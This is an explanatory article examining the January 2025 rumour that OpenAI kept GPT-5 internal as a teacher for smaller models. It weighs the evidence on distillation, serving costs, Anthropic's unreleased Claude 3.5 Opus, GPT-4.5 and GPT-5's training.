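# The January 2025 theory that OpenAI kept GPT-5 internal to train smaller models

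## What the essay claimed and how it became a rumour

GPT-5 is a large language model, the kind of system that runs the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI, the American company that makes both, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with the announcement *Introducing GPT‑5*. Seven months earlier, a rumour had spread that OpenAI had already finished GPT-5 and was keeping it in-house to train the smaller, cheaper models it sold to the public.

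The story goes back to *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, an essay by Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. He published it in the week before 20 January 2025, as his digest of that date, *Weekly Top Picks #95*, lists it among the week's posts (Romero, 2025). Romero hypothesised that OpenAI gained more from using GPT-5 internally than it would have from offering it to ChatGPT's millions of users. He meant a gain in better training data rather than money, which would speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

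Romero called this a rumour in the title, but in the text he called it "pure speculation", wrote that no leak or insider account confirmed it, and told readers that he was "building the theory with this post". He pointed to no existing rumour of a hidden GPT-5. He was a newsletter writer who pieced the theory together from public reports and said he was giving "the rumor mill a spin". When a reader of The Algorithmic Bridge joked in the comments about tin foil hats, Romero replied that he would have thought the same with that headline, "but the story deserved it".

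No product was named GPT-5 in January 2025, so the essay's use of the name is ambiguous. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal had reported on a project "officially called GPT-5 and code-named Orion", in a story that the LifeArchitect page *GPT-5* quotes at length. Romero (2024), in *15 Things I Think About GPT-5*, also described Orion as "the thing everyone calls GPT-5". The essay's "GPT-5" is therefore most naturally read as Orion, a particular very large model that OpenAI had been training during 2024.

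### The terms, and the models of January 2025

The argument depends on how companies build these models and what it costs to run them. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge body of data. Post-training turns the result into a useful product, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference on every request, so the inference bill grows with the number of users. Companies measure and price this use in tokens, units of text about three quarters of an English word long.

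Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher has written, which is one kind of synthetic data, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Either way, the student gains some of the teacher's ability but stays small, so it needs less computing power to run. Distillation is common practice and does not require the teacher to be kept secret.

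OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The company also sold o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long written chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI had taken o1 out of beta in December and announced a successor, o3, which was still in testing when BGR published Chris Smith's *Rumors Are Swirling That OpenAI Is On The Brink Of AGI* on 17 January. OpenAI's rival Anthropic offered its Claude models in three sizes: Opus (the largest), Sonnet and Haiku (the smallest). In October 2024 Anthropic had released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users nicknamed Sonnet 3.6 and Romero rated above GPT-4o, but it had not released a Claude 3.5 Opus.

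### The chain of inference

That gap is where Romero's essay begins. Its reasoning then runs from Anthropic to OpenAI in six steps.

1. Claude 3.5 Opus went missing. Observers expected it in the autumn of 2024, and on 22 October Anthropic released the improved Sonnet instead. This step has a source: Bloomberg reported in November that Anthropic had trained the larger model and found the improvement too small for its size and cost. In the passage of that report that the developer Simon Willison quotes, an Anthropic spokesperson put the model's removal from the company's website down to marketing, and Anthropic's chief executive still planned to release it.

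2. Anthropic used the missing model as a teacher. This too has a source, but only one. The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote on 11 December that Anthropic had used Claude 3.5 Opus to generate synthetic data and to help improve Sonnet.

3. The public models had shrunk. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, estimated in December that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. Outside estimates for the older and weaker GPT-4 stood near 1.8 trillion. Erdil had no access to the companies' figures and warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of two.

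4. OpenAI was under the same pressures as Anthropic. It had some 300 million weekly users to serve, and the Wall Street Journal had described Orion as better than OpenAI's existing models but not by enough to justify the cost of running it. The press reports support the pressures. That the same pressures would produce the same decision is Romero's own inference.

5. So OpenAI, too, was keeping a large model back as a teacher. No report that Romero cited put it that way. He got here by analogy with Anthropic.

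6. The hidden teacher was GPT-5. Here the essay invites the reader to "venture a name", and the candidate is the big, disappointing model of the Journal's story.

The best-sourced part of this chain concerns Anthropic, and the sources contain no direct evidence of OpenAI's conduct. The closest is Erdil's opinion that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both "likely been distilled down from larger models". The larger model need not have been hidden, since GPT-4 was several times the size of GPT-4o by the same estimates and the public had been using it since 2023.

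Erdil had also raised the possibility of overtraining, which means training a small model on far more text than would make the best use of a fixed training budget. The extra training cost is recovered later because the small model costs less to run, and the method needs no teacher model. Romero dismissed this option because he thought the companies had run out of high-quality text, citing remarks by Elon Musk and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. That is a weak reason to rule it out, since the models in question already existed, and a shortage at the end of 2024 is little evidence of how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o before May.

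Romero acknowledged that he had not shown the theory to be true. "There's a gap between something being reasonable—even likely—and it being true," he wrote. He also suggested a further motive for keeping GPT-5 internal. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main backer, excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could license, and the two companies had privately defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. By holding GPT-5 back, OpenAI would avoid having to declare whether the model qualified. Romero then partly withdrew the point, because a company that expected $100 billion from GPT-5 would hardly mind triggering the clause. Even if OpenAI had a motive to hide such a model, that would not be evidence that the model existed.

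Readers who commented on The Algorithmic Bridge were mostly persuaded, and one called the theory "the most likely explanation of what is happening". The most careful reply came from a reader who considered the hardware. This reader argued that each full GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the computing power of the one before, and that nobody expected a cluster big enough for the next such jump before about mid-2025. By January, OpenAI could plausibly have trained a model at most half a generation ahead, the reader reasoned, and references to a "GPT-4.5-preview" had already appeared in ChatGPT's code. Romero conceded that he had exaggerated in calling the training of a giant model "a piece of cake".

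The same reader pointed out that OpenAI had probably not begun training any model of that larger size when it released GPT-4o. This fits the Journal's account, which Romero relied on, that OpenAI's researchers were not ready for another large Orion run until May 2024, the month GPT-4o launched, and expected the run to last until November. OpenAI could have used a model from that run to train later versions of GPT-4o, or o3, but not the original GPT-4o.

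### Four claims to test

The essay's conclusion bundles together several claims, and Romero did not hold them all with the same confidence.

- A finished GPT-5 existed in January 2025. Romero thought this likely.
- GPT-5 was training the models that the public used. His own digest put the candidates as a string of questions: "GPT-4o? o1? o3?"
- OpenAI might never release GPT-5. He called this "plausible", on the argument that reasoning models kept raising the standard that GPT-5 would have to beat.
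- The leading companies would pull ahead out of public sight, with each hidden model producing better data for the next. This one hung on an "if": it would follow if OpenAI and Anthropic had truly begun recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, with humans still involved.

Any of these could be true without the others. OpenAI might have had a finished GPT-5 that it didn't use to train other models, or it might have trained them with a different secret model. Romero later adopted the second position. In *GPT-5*, an article published in The Algorithmic Bridge in August 2025, shortly before the release, he wrote that he had been right in January except that the teacher model was "an unnamed model they keep in the shadows". He also wrote that the big model OpenAI had meant to call GPT-5 had been released as GPT-4.5. He did not say how he knew about the unnamed model.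 His revised theory keeps the claim about training but drops the claim about GPT-5, and it is much harder to check because an unnamed model can't be matched to a product announcement.

### From "speculation" to "revealed"

The essay came out in a week when OpenAI employees had been posting teasers on X. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) quotes a post by one OpenAI researcher, Stephen McAleer, who wrote that he missed the days when they did not yet know how to create superintelligence. Romero took the staff's excitement as a hint that his theory was right. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen took it as a hint in favour of his own theory, that OpenAI's reasoning models were producing the training data for their successors. People soon confused the two theories.

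An X account misreported Gwern's version almost at once. On 16 January it summarised him as saying that OpenAI "may have chosen to keep its 'o1-pro' model private" in order to train o3. BGR reported the next day that Gwern had actually expressed surprise that OpenAI was *not* keeping o1-pro private.

Romero's theory spread through video. According to Chaindesk's machine-made summary, the YouTube video *This GPT-5 NEWS Could Change EVERYTHING* credited Romero by name and presented his article as an account of a "rumor". The website Geeky Gadgets then wrote up a video by the channel TheAIGRID, apparently the same one. Its article never mentions Romero. It opens with "ongoing speculation" about GPT-5, but its list of key points states as fact that advanced models like GPT-5 "are often kept internal" to drive research and generate synthetic data. This implies that GPT-5 existed and that OpenAI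 was withholding it.

On 20 January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and that OpenAI was not about to deploy AGI and had not built it. He promised "some very cool stuff" and asked his followers to "chill and cut your expectations 100x", as quoted by The Decoder. Three days earlier, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had complained of "vague AI hype" and written that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

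Altman's post did not deny the GPT-5 story, since a company can truthfully deny having built AGI while keeping a large, expensive and slightly disappointing language model for its own use. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) traces the rumours Altman was answering to the staff teasers and Gwern's post, and mentions neither Romero nor GPT-5. In his digest of the same day, Romero cited Altman's post as an example of his habit of alternating hype with "dehype".

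The denial did little to slow the story. By 31 January a blog on AI in higher education was carrying an item from the site PassionateGeeks under the headline *OpenAI employees "crazy hint" that ASI has been successfully developed internally?*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The headline continues, "It was revealed that GPT-5 was trained but hidden", although nobody had revealed anything in the meantime. The item combines Gwern's speculation about future reasoning models with Romero's about distillation and credits neither. The body text still uses the word "rumor" for the hidden models, so the certainty is mostly in the headline, as it was in Romero's piece. But the item drops his question marks and presents GPT-4o, o1 and o3 simply as models that it is "more cost-effective" to distil from GPT-5.

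A similar theory, about Anthropic rather than OpenAI, appeared in August 2026. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, whose team had supplied the claim about Claude 3.5 Opus, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. AI news accounts were sharing the theory with siren emojis within about a day, according to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026).

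## The case for a hidden teacher model

Romero chose not to explain how distillation works in the essay, but the theory depends on it. Keeping a large model in-house makes sense only if it can greatly improve a smaller one for much less than it would cost to offer the large model to the public.

### How a teacher improves a student

The classic method has the student match the teacher's probabilities. In ordinary pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If a sentence runs "she poured the tea into the" and continues with "cup", the model learns that "cup" was right and nothing about the alternatives. A teacher might give "cup" 70 percent, "mug" 20 percent and "piano" almost nothing. A student that has to match all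 of these numbers learns more from the same sentence. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the student's loss for one token as

$$L_{KD} = -\tau^2 \sum_a \sigma_a\!\left(\frac{z_T}{\tau}\right)\log \sigma_a\!\left(\frac{z_S}{\tau}\right)$$

where $z_T$ and $z_S$ are the raw scores that the teacher and the student give to the possible tokens, $\sigma_a$ turns those scores into the probability of token $a$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The term $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so that less likely tokens such as "mug" count for more, and the factor $\tau^2$ makes up for the weaker training signal that flattening causes. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities as they are. The method needs the teacher's full set of scores.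 A company has these for its own models and does not normally give them to customers.

A simpler method is to train the student on the teacher's answers. This needs only text, so the teacher can also be a competitor's model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main weakness, which is that the student is trained on the teacher's sentences but in use has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

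Companies usually filter the answers first. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues of SemiAnalysis, 2024) describes rejection sampling, in which a model writes many candidate solutions to a programming task and only those that pass the tests go into the training set. The result can be better than the teacher's typical work, because a teacher that solves a problem once in ten attempts still supplies one correct solution, though the company also pays to generate the nine failures. When no program can test an answer, another model grades it. Meta used an earlier version of its Llama 3 model to grade code that would not run as written.

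The teacher can also score the student's own answers. Its judgments can be used to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the student's reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for the general-purpose part of its training. It had one of its models compare each pair of answers four times, in shuffled order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it token by token, which corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

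The best public measurement from the time of Romero's essay is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. The other, the distilled version, learned only from 800,000 samples generated with R1. On AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 47.0 percent of the problems on a single attempt, and the distilled version solved 72.6 percent. R1 itself, which is about twenty times larger than the Qwen model, solved 79.8 percent. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the distilled version scored 57.2 percent and the reinforcement learning version 40.2 percent.

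This strongly supports the theory's claim about training. It doesn't support the claim about secrecy, because DeepSeek released the teacher model along with the student models.

Research in 2026, mostly on student models of four billion parameters or fewer, has improved the method and also found limits to it. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation often beats both reinforcement learning and training on the teacher's written answers. It also describes a correction to the teacher's scores that requires the version of the teacher from before reinforcement learning. Only the developer of a closed model has that version, so a company has an advantage in distilling from its own models.

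A bigger teacher is not always better, though. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse because the student can no longer imitate it, an effect known as the capacity gap. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher gave significantly worse guidance than its 1.7-billion-parameter counterpart. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) suggests that the teacher's post-training is what matters. Teachers with extra post-training improved their students even on problems the teachers had failed to solve, while teachers trained with the same recipe as the student did not help even on problems they had solved. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), across 27 combinations of training route, model size and benchmark, no student solved more problems in a single attempt after distillation than it had solved at least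 once in many attempts before. Distillation made the students more reliable but barely changed the range of problems they could solve.

None of these experiments used a teacher close to GPT-4 in size, so they can't show what Orion could have taught GPT-4o. But they weaken the assumption in Romero's essay that a giant model is the natural teacher. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge made the related point at the time that a model that thinks for longer can write the training answers for one that thinks less, even if it is no larger. Romero agreed and said he had left this out to keep the story simple.

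### What a large model costs to serve

The economic side of the theory starts from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), which estimates model sizes from speed and price. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory as it generates text, so a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second to each user and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, ran at about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

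Erdil then used Epoch AI's internal model of running costs, with Nvidia's H200 chips priced at $3 an hour, to estimate that GPT-4 would have to shrink to about an eighth of its size to run comfortably at GPT-4o's speed. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, that gives roughly 200 billion for GPT-4o.

Even at 400 billion parameters, the upper end of Erdil's stated error, GPT-4o would be less than a quarter the size of GPT-4. The figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI has never confirmed, is less certain. The estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also less reliable. Anthropic served Sonnet at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million tokens, and Erdil thought a very well optimised setup might have served even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without a loss. The 400 billion estimate therefore depends on Anthropic charging well above its costs.

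Besides distillation and overtraining, Erdil named the rise of reasoning models as a reason models had shrunk, because they produce so many tokens per answer that cheap, fast generation becomes more valuable. He also expected the trend to reverse, and gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, probably due in the first half of 2025, would be larger than GPT-4. Romero used Erdil's numbers but concluded that the companies would keep selling smaller models.

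Rough numbers are enough to check the cost argument. If each of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users draws an assumed 10,000 output tokens a week, or about 7,500 words, the total is 3 trillion tokens a week. That can be compared with a one-off synthetic dataset of 10 billion tokens at three prices per million output tokens: the $10 that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o, the $150 it later charged for GPT-4.5, and the $3,000 that Erdil guessed for a hypothetical model of 100 trillion parameters.

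| Price per million output tokens | Serving all users for one week | Writing the dataset once |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $30 million | $100,000 |
| $150 | $450 million | $1.5 million |
| $3,000 | $9 billion | $30 million |

These are list prices, which include a margin, so a company's own costs would normally be lower. The ratio between the two columns is the same at any price, because a week of serving takes 300 times as many tokens as the dataset.

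Ten billion tokens is also a realistic amount. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a competition mathematics set, and 800,000 answers of that length would come to 7 billion. If rejection sampling discarded nine in ten answers, the bill at $150 per million tokens would rise to $15 million, still a thirtieth of the cost of one week's serving.

The $3,000 row is the least realistic of the three. Romero's essay quoted that figure to show how expensive GPT-5 might be, but in the comments he doubted that GPT-5 had even a tenth as many parameters as Erdil's hypothetical model.

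### Why not sell it at a high price?

The table explains why OpenAI would not give a very large model to everyone who uses ChatGPT, but not why it would refuse to sell the model to anyone. A company can charge a high price to the few customers who will pay it. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, five times the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024). One of Romero's readers raised this objection, and Romero replied that very high prices would leave Anthropic in bad shape and that the model earned a better return as a teacher.

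Understanding AI extended the objection, arguing that OpenAI would have sold a dramatically better model if it had one. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month version of ChatGPT, so it evidently believed that some customers would pay a premium. That it was not selling such a model suggested that Orion was not "that amazing".

The theory has a better defence than the one Romero gave. Chips were scarce, and a chip that serves a large model to a handful of customers can't generate training data at the same time. Altman had written on Reddit that OpenAI faced "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" over its computing power, according to a November 2024 Bloomberg report that NDTV republished. Selling a model also lets competitors train on its output, which a company can avoid by keeping its best teacher model internal. Patel and colleagues name synthetic data from GPT-4 as one of the main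 reasons so many open-source and Chinese developers caught up so fast.

The study by Busbridge and colleagues raises a different difficulty, which is whether a teacher is worth training in the first place. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and counted the computing cost of distillation, in the case where the company pays for everything, as

$$\text{cost} \approx 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T$$

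Here $F(N)$ is the computation a model with $N$ parameters needs to process one token, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the subscripts stand for student and teacher. The terms are, in order, the computation for training the student, running the teacher over the student's training text, and training the teacher. If the teacher is nine times the student's size, as GPT-4 would be to GPT-4o, and computation per token is proportional to size, then running the teacher takes three times as much computation as training the student.

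Whenever the compute budget included training the teacher, the student performed worse than a model of the same size given ordinary pretraining with the whole budget. If the budget also included running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student. Distillation was better only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and then only when the compute used to train the student stayed below a limit that rose with the student's size.

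If the result from Busbridge and colleagues holds at much larger sizes, a company would be unwise to build a giant model just to teach one small one. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Romero's version, in which the training money was already spent and the model taught several others. The study also concerns distillation during pretraining, where the teacher must process every token the student learns from, while the use that SemiAnalysis reported at Anthropic came in post-training, which takes far less data. But one of the "other uses" that Busbridge and colleagues have in mind for a teacher is serving it to customers, so their results give a company a reason to reuse a large model but not to hide it.

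### The Claude 3.5 Opus precedent

Only Anthropic had been explicitly reported to be doing what Romero described. On 8 October 2024, its website still listed Claude 3.5 Opus as coming "Later this year". By 22 October, when the upgraded Sonnet came out, the entry was gone, as Willison (2024) confirmed from an archived copy in the *Wayback Machine*.

Patel and colleagues named no source for their claim that the missing model had helped to train the new Sonnet. They also wrote that the missing model had "performed well" and that Anthropic had used it for reward modelling and synthetic data. Bloomberg's report of the disappointing results relied on one person familiar with the matter and did not mention the model being used as a teacher.

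Patel and colleagues dismissed the talk of poor results as scaremongering. Understanding AI argued that the two accounts were closer than this dismissal implied, since in both Anthropic trained the model and then chose not to release it. A model that disappoints as a product can still be useful for training smaller models.

On 11 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a vaguer explanation of why the new Sonnet was so much better at programming. He attributed it to improvements "across the board", in both pretraining and post-training, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. If that is right, Claude 3.5 Opus can't be the whole explanation, because Patel and colleagues credit it only with helping in post-training.

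On 29 January 2025, about two weeks after Romero's essay, Amodei published something close to a denial in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which argued that DeepSeek's low training costs were less remarkable than they looked. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that, despite rumours, no larger or costlier model was involved in its training. The denial supports the cost figure, which would have been misleading if the training had also relied on a much more expensive model.

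Two models were called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei wrote that Sonnet was trained 9–12 months before his essay, which means roughly February to April 2024. Those dates fit the original model, released in June, but Anthropic can hardly have finished the October upgrade by April. He also wrote that Sonnet was released 15 months after GPT-4, which again gives June. If he meant the original, his denial does not contradict the SemiAnalysis claim, which was about the upgrade.

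However, the rumour was about Claude 3.5 Opus and the October Sonnet, so a denial that left out the October model would not have addressed it. Amodei also wrote that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" in many tests, and the latest Sonnet that Anthropic offered in January 2025 was the upgraded October version. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took the denial broadly, as a dismissal of the story about synthetic data from Opus 3.5.

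The dates favour the narrow reading, but the context favours the broad one. Amodei may have chosen his words with care, or he may have treated two models as one because they shared a name. Anthropic does not appear to have clarified this, and it never released a Claude 3.5 Opus. If the broad reading is correct, the head of the company has directly contradicted Romero's precedent. The precedent remains possible under the narrow reading, but it still depends on a single passage with no named source.

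The SemiAnalysis article only hinted that OpenAI was doing the same. In December, before Romero's essay, Understanding AI took the article to imply that OpenAI was also using Orion to write training data and judge the output of smaller models. Using Orion this way would not mean OpenAI had decided to keep it internal. Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI was putting Orion through months of post-training, which is routine before a release, and one of them thought OpenAI was unlikely to release it before early 2025.

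## The rival account: what OpenAI released

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, about six weeks after Romero's essay. According to the rival account, OpenAI had trained a very large model, judged the improvement too small to justify the cost or the name GPT-5, and sold the model anyway as GPT-4.5. OpenAI released a different model as GPT-5 in August.

### Orion in the press

Most of this account was published before Romero wrote. *The Information* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI was developing a flagship model code-named Orion and using another internal model, Strawberry, to generate training data for it. OpenAI later released Strawberry as o1. In October, *The Verge* reported that Orion would launch by December and that OpenAI's researchers had held a happy hour in September to celebrate finishing its training, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *OpenAI plans to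 release its next big AI model by December* (2024). A spokesperson replied that OpenAI had no plans "to release a model code-named Orion this year" (Boet, *OpenAI Says It Won't Release a Model Called Orion This Year*). The denial was accurate, but it covered only the last two months of 2024.

The reports then turned gloomy. In November, OpenAI employees told The Information that Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than GPT-4's over GPT-3, and that Orion was not reliably better at programming, according to Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?* The Wall Street Journal's December story described at least two large training runs that fell short of researchers' hopes. During the second, researchers discovered that the training data was less varied than they had thought, but OpenAI had already spent too much to start again.

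*The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025) added two sources, former OpenAI employees who told Kahn that the company had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5.

Reports differ on when the training ended. The Verge's source said it ended in September, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI had expected the run to last through November. The Verge's date fits better with Bloomberg's November report that Orion was already in post-training. Either way, by the time Romero published his essay, OpenAI probably had a trained model that it had once planned to call GPT-5. That part of his theory was close to the truth, but newspapers had already reported something similar.

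### GPT-4.5

On 12 February 2025, less than a month after the essay, Altman published a roadmap on X that listed Orion and GPT-5 as separate releases. OpenAI would next release GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally", as its last model without built-in reasoning. GPT-5 would come later and combine the GPT models with reasoning models such as o3 in a single system, which even free users would get. Altman said both releases were "weeks/months" away (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*).

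OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called GPT-4.5 the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". At first, only developers and subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro could use it. Altman said this was because OpenAI had run out of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run these models) and that it would add tens of thousands the following week, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of GPT-4.5, a ‘Different Kind of Intelligence’*. Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet* lists the developer prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o.

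OpenAI's own test results show why the model was hard to sell at that price. The launch post compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model run at a high-effort setting.

| Test (percent) | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
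| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming jobs | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU, general knowledge in many languages | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test listed, but it scored far below the small reasoning model in mathematics and on one of the two programming tests. Its strengths were factual knowledge and conversation, and human testers preferred it to GPT-4o on roughly 57 to 63 percent of queries, depending on the type.

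Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, concluded from o1's lead over GPT-4.5 on most problems that pretraining "isn't the optimal place to spend compute", as Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quotes him. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI also found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than the October 2024 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster", according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

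The table bears out Romero's argument that reasoning models were raising the standard a big model without reasoning had to meet. OpenAI released the model anyway and charged fifteen times GPT-4o's price for output, though Altman warned that it "won't crunch benchmarks". A reader had correctly told Romero that a company could simply sell such a model at a high price.

Despite GPT-4.5's high price, OpenAI sold it to developers for less than half a year. In the launch post, OpenAI called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and warned that it might not keep offering it through its API, the service developers use to build on its models. By early August OpenAI had withdrawn it from the API, as Romero noted in The Algorithmic Bridge. The economic pressure in Romero's theory was real, but it led OpenAI to sell the model briefly and then withdraw it, rather than hide it from the start.

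### GPT-5 and its training

The GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 was a system of several models. A fast model answered most questions, a reasoning model took the harder ones, and a router chose between them. OpenAI made it the default in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and others, and offered it to free users too, whereas the theory had described a model too expensive to serve to the public.

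It is also doubtful that this GPT-5 existed in January. As late as June 2025, OpenAI considered none of the models it was developing good enough for the name, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which summarises a report by The Information. This is not proof, because OpenAI could have trained the model early and named it late, but it is hard to reconcile with a GPT-5 that was finished and being used to train smaller models in January.

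GPT-5 was not the largest training run either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to need less computation than its predecessor. Companies used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training, so in the paper's round numbers, a model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Around September 2024, researchers developed the post-training methods behind reasoning models. With those methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining up to the same overall performance, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

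These sums are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI's accounts. Epoch AI expected the true cost of GPT-4.5 to be slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on its Grok 4 model. It based its estimate of the tenfold saving on limited data. The comparison also covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5.

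According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because post-training needs many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a bigger model. The analysts say OpenAI was also short of time and suitable data while Anthropic was beating it at programming. They think GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build "GPT-5", which agrees with Kahn's sources.

Epoch AI's analysis weakens one of Romero's main arguments, that small models could hardly have improved so much without a giant teacher model. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is another way to get the same improvement. The analysis doesn't rule out a teacher, however. Epoch AI called it plausible that a larger model could write training data for a smaller one, and wondered whether the larger model's compute should then count toward the smaller one's.

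The supply of chips limited how large a hidden teacher could have been. A full successor to GPT-4 would have needed around $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations in pretraining, based on the trend of earlier GPT generations. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have had to devote around half of them to the run for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" for a company with customers to serve. Transformer reports that he did not expect any company to complete such a run until 2027. These figures support the reader of The Algorithmic Bridge who had argued that, given the available hardware, OpenAI could be at most half a generation ahead.

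### The teacher that OpenAI named

At the GPT-5 launch event, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics better than raw web text could, according to the machine-generated transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*. He stressed that the aim was to produce the right kind of data rather than more of it. He said the method "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", with each generation of models helping to train the next. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Forward Future that synthetic data had helped GPT-5 most in areas such as programming.

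Romero theorized that GPT-5 was a secret model used to teach smaller ones, but according to Bubeck, GPT-5 was itself taught by a model that OpenAI had been selling since April.

Bubeck's account is much closer to what Gwern Branwen had proposed in January. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Gwern wrote that much of the point of a model like o1 is "to generate training data for the next model". He proposed that when o1 reaches the right answer after several false starts, OpenAI can cut out the dead ends and train o3 on the clean version. The student then learns to reach such answers more directly, and its teacher does not have to be a giant model.

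Gwern wrote about using solved problems to train the next reasoning model, whereas Bubeck described teaching material on complex topics. Gwern also saw little point in deploying such models, but OpenAI both sold o3 and used it as a teacher. Gwern was still right that an existing reasoning model would help train its successor.

OpenAI had described something similar for GPT-4.5, the model that Romero cast as the teacher but that had also learned from smaller models. In its launch post, the company said new techniques for training larger models "with data derived from smaller models" had made GPT-4.5 better at following a user's intent and at natural conversation. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* also lists text from smaller models among its training data. If The Information was right about Strawberry, an early form of o1 was one of the models that helped train Orion.

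But OpenAI had more than one version of o3. In December 2024 the company published very strong test results for a model called o3. When researchers turned it into a chat model for customers, those gains "largely vanished", two people involved told The Information. The Decoder describes the stronger internal version as an o3 "teacher model" and notes that the public o3 did worse on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles. Bubeck did not specify which o3 had written the curriculum. If it was the internal one, a model the public could not use did help to train GPT-5, though a weaker version of it was public.

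In August 2024, five months before Romero's essay, *The Information* reported that OpenAI wanted to put a smaller version of Strawberry, distilled from the unreleased original, into a chatbot. Romero did not cite this report, although it was better evidence about OpenAI than his analogy with Anthropic. It supports his general idea about distillation, but with a reasoning model as the teacher instead of GPT-5.

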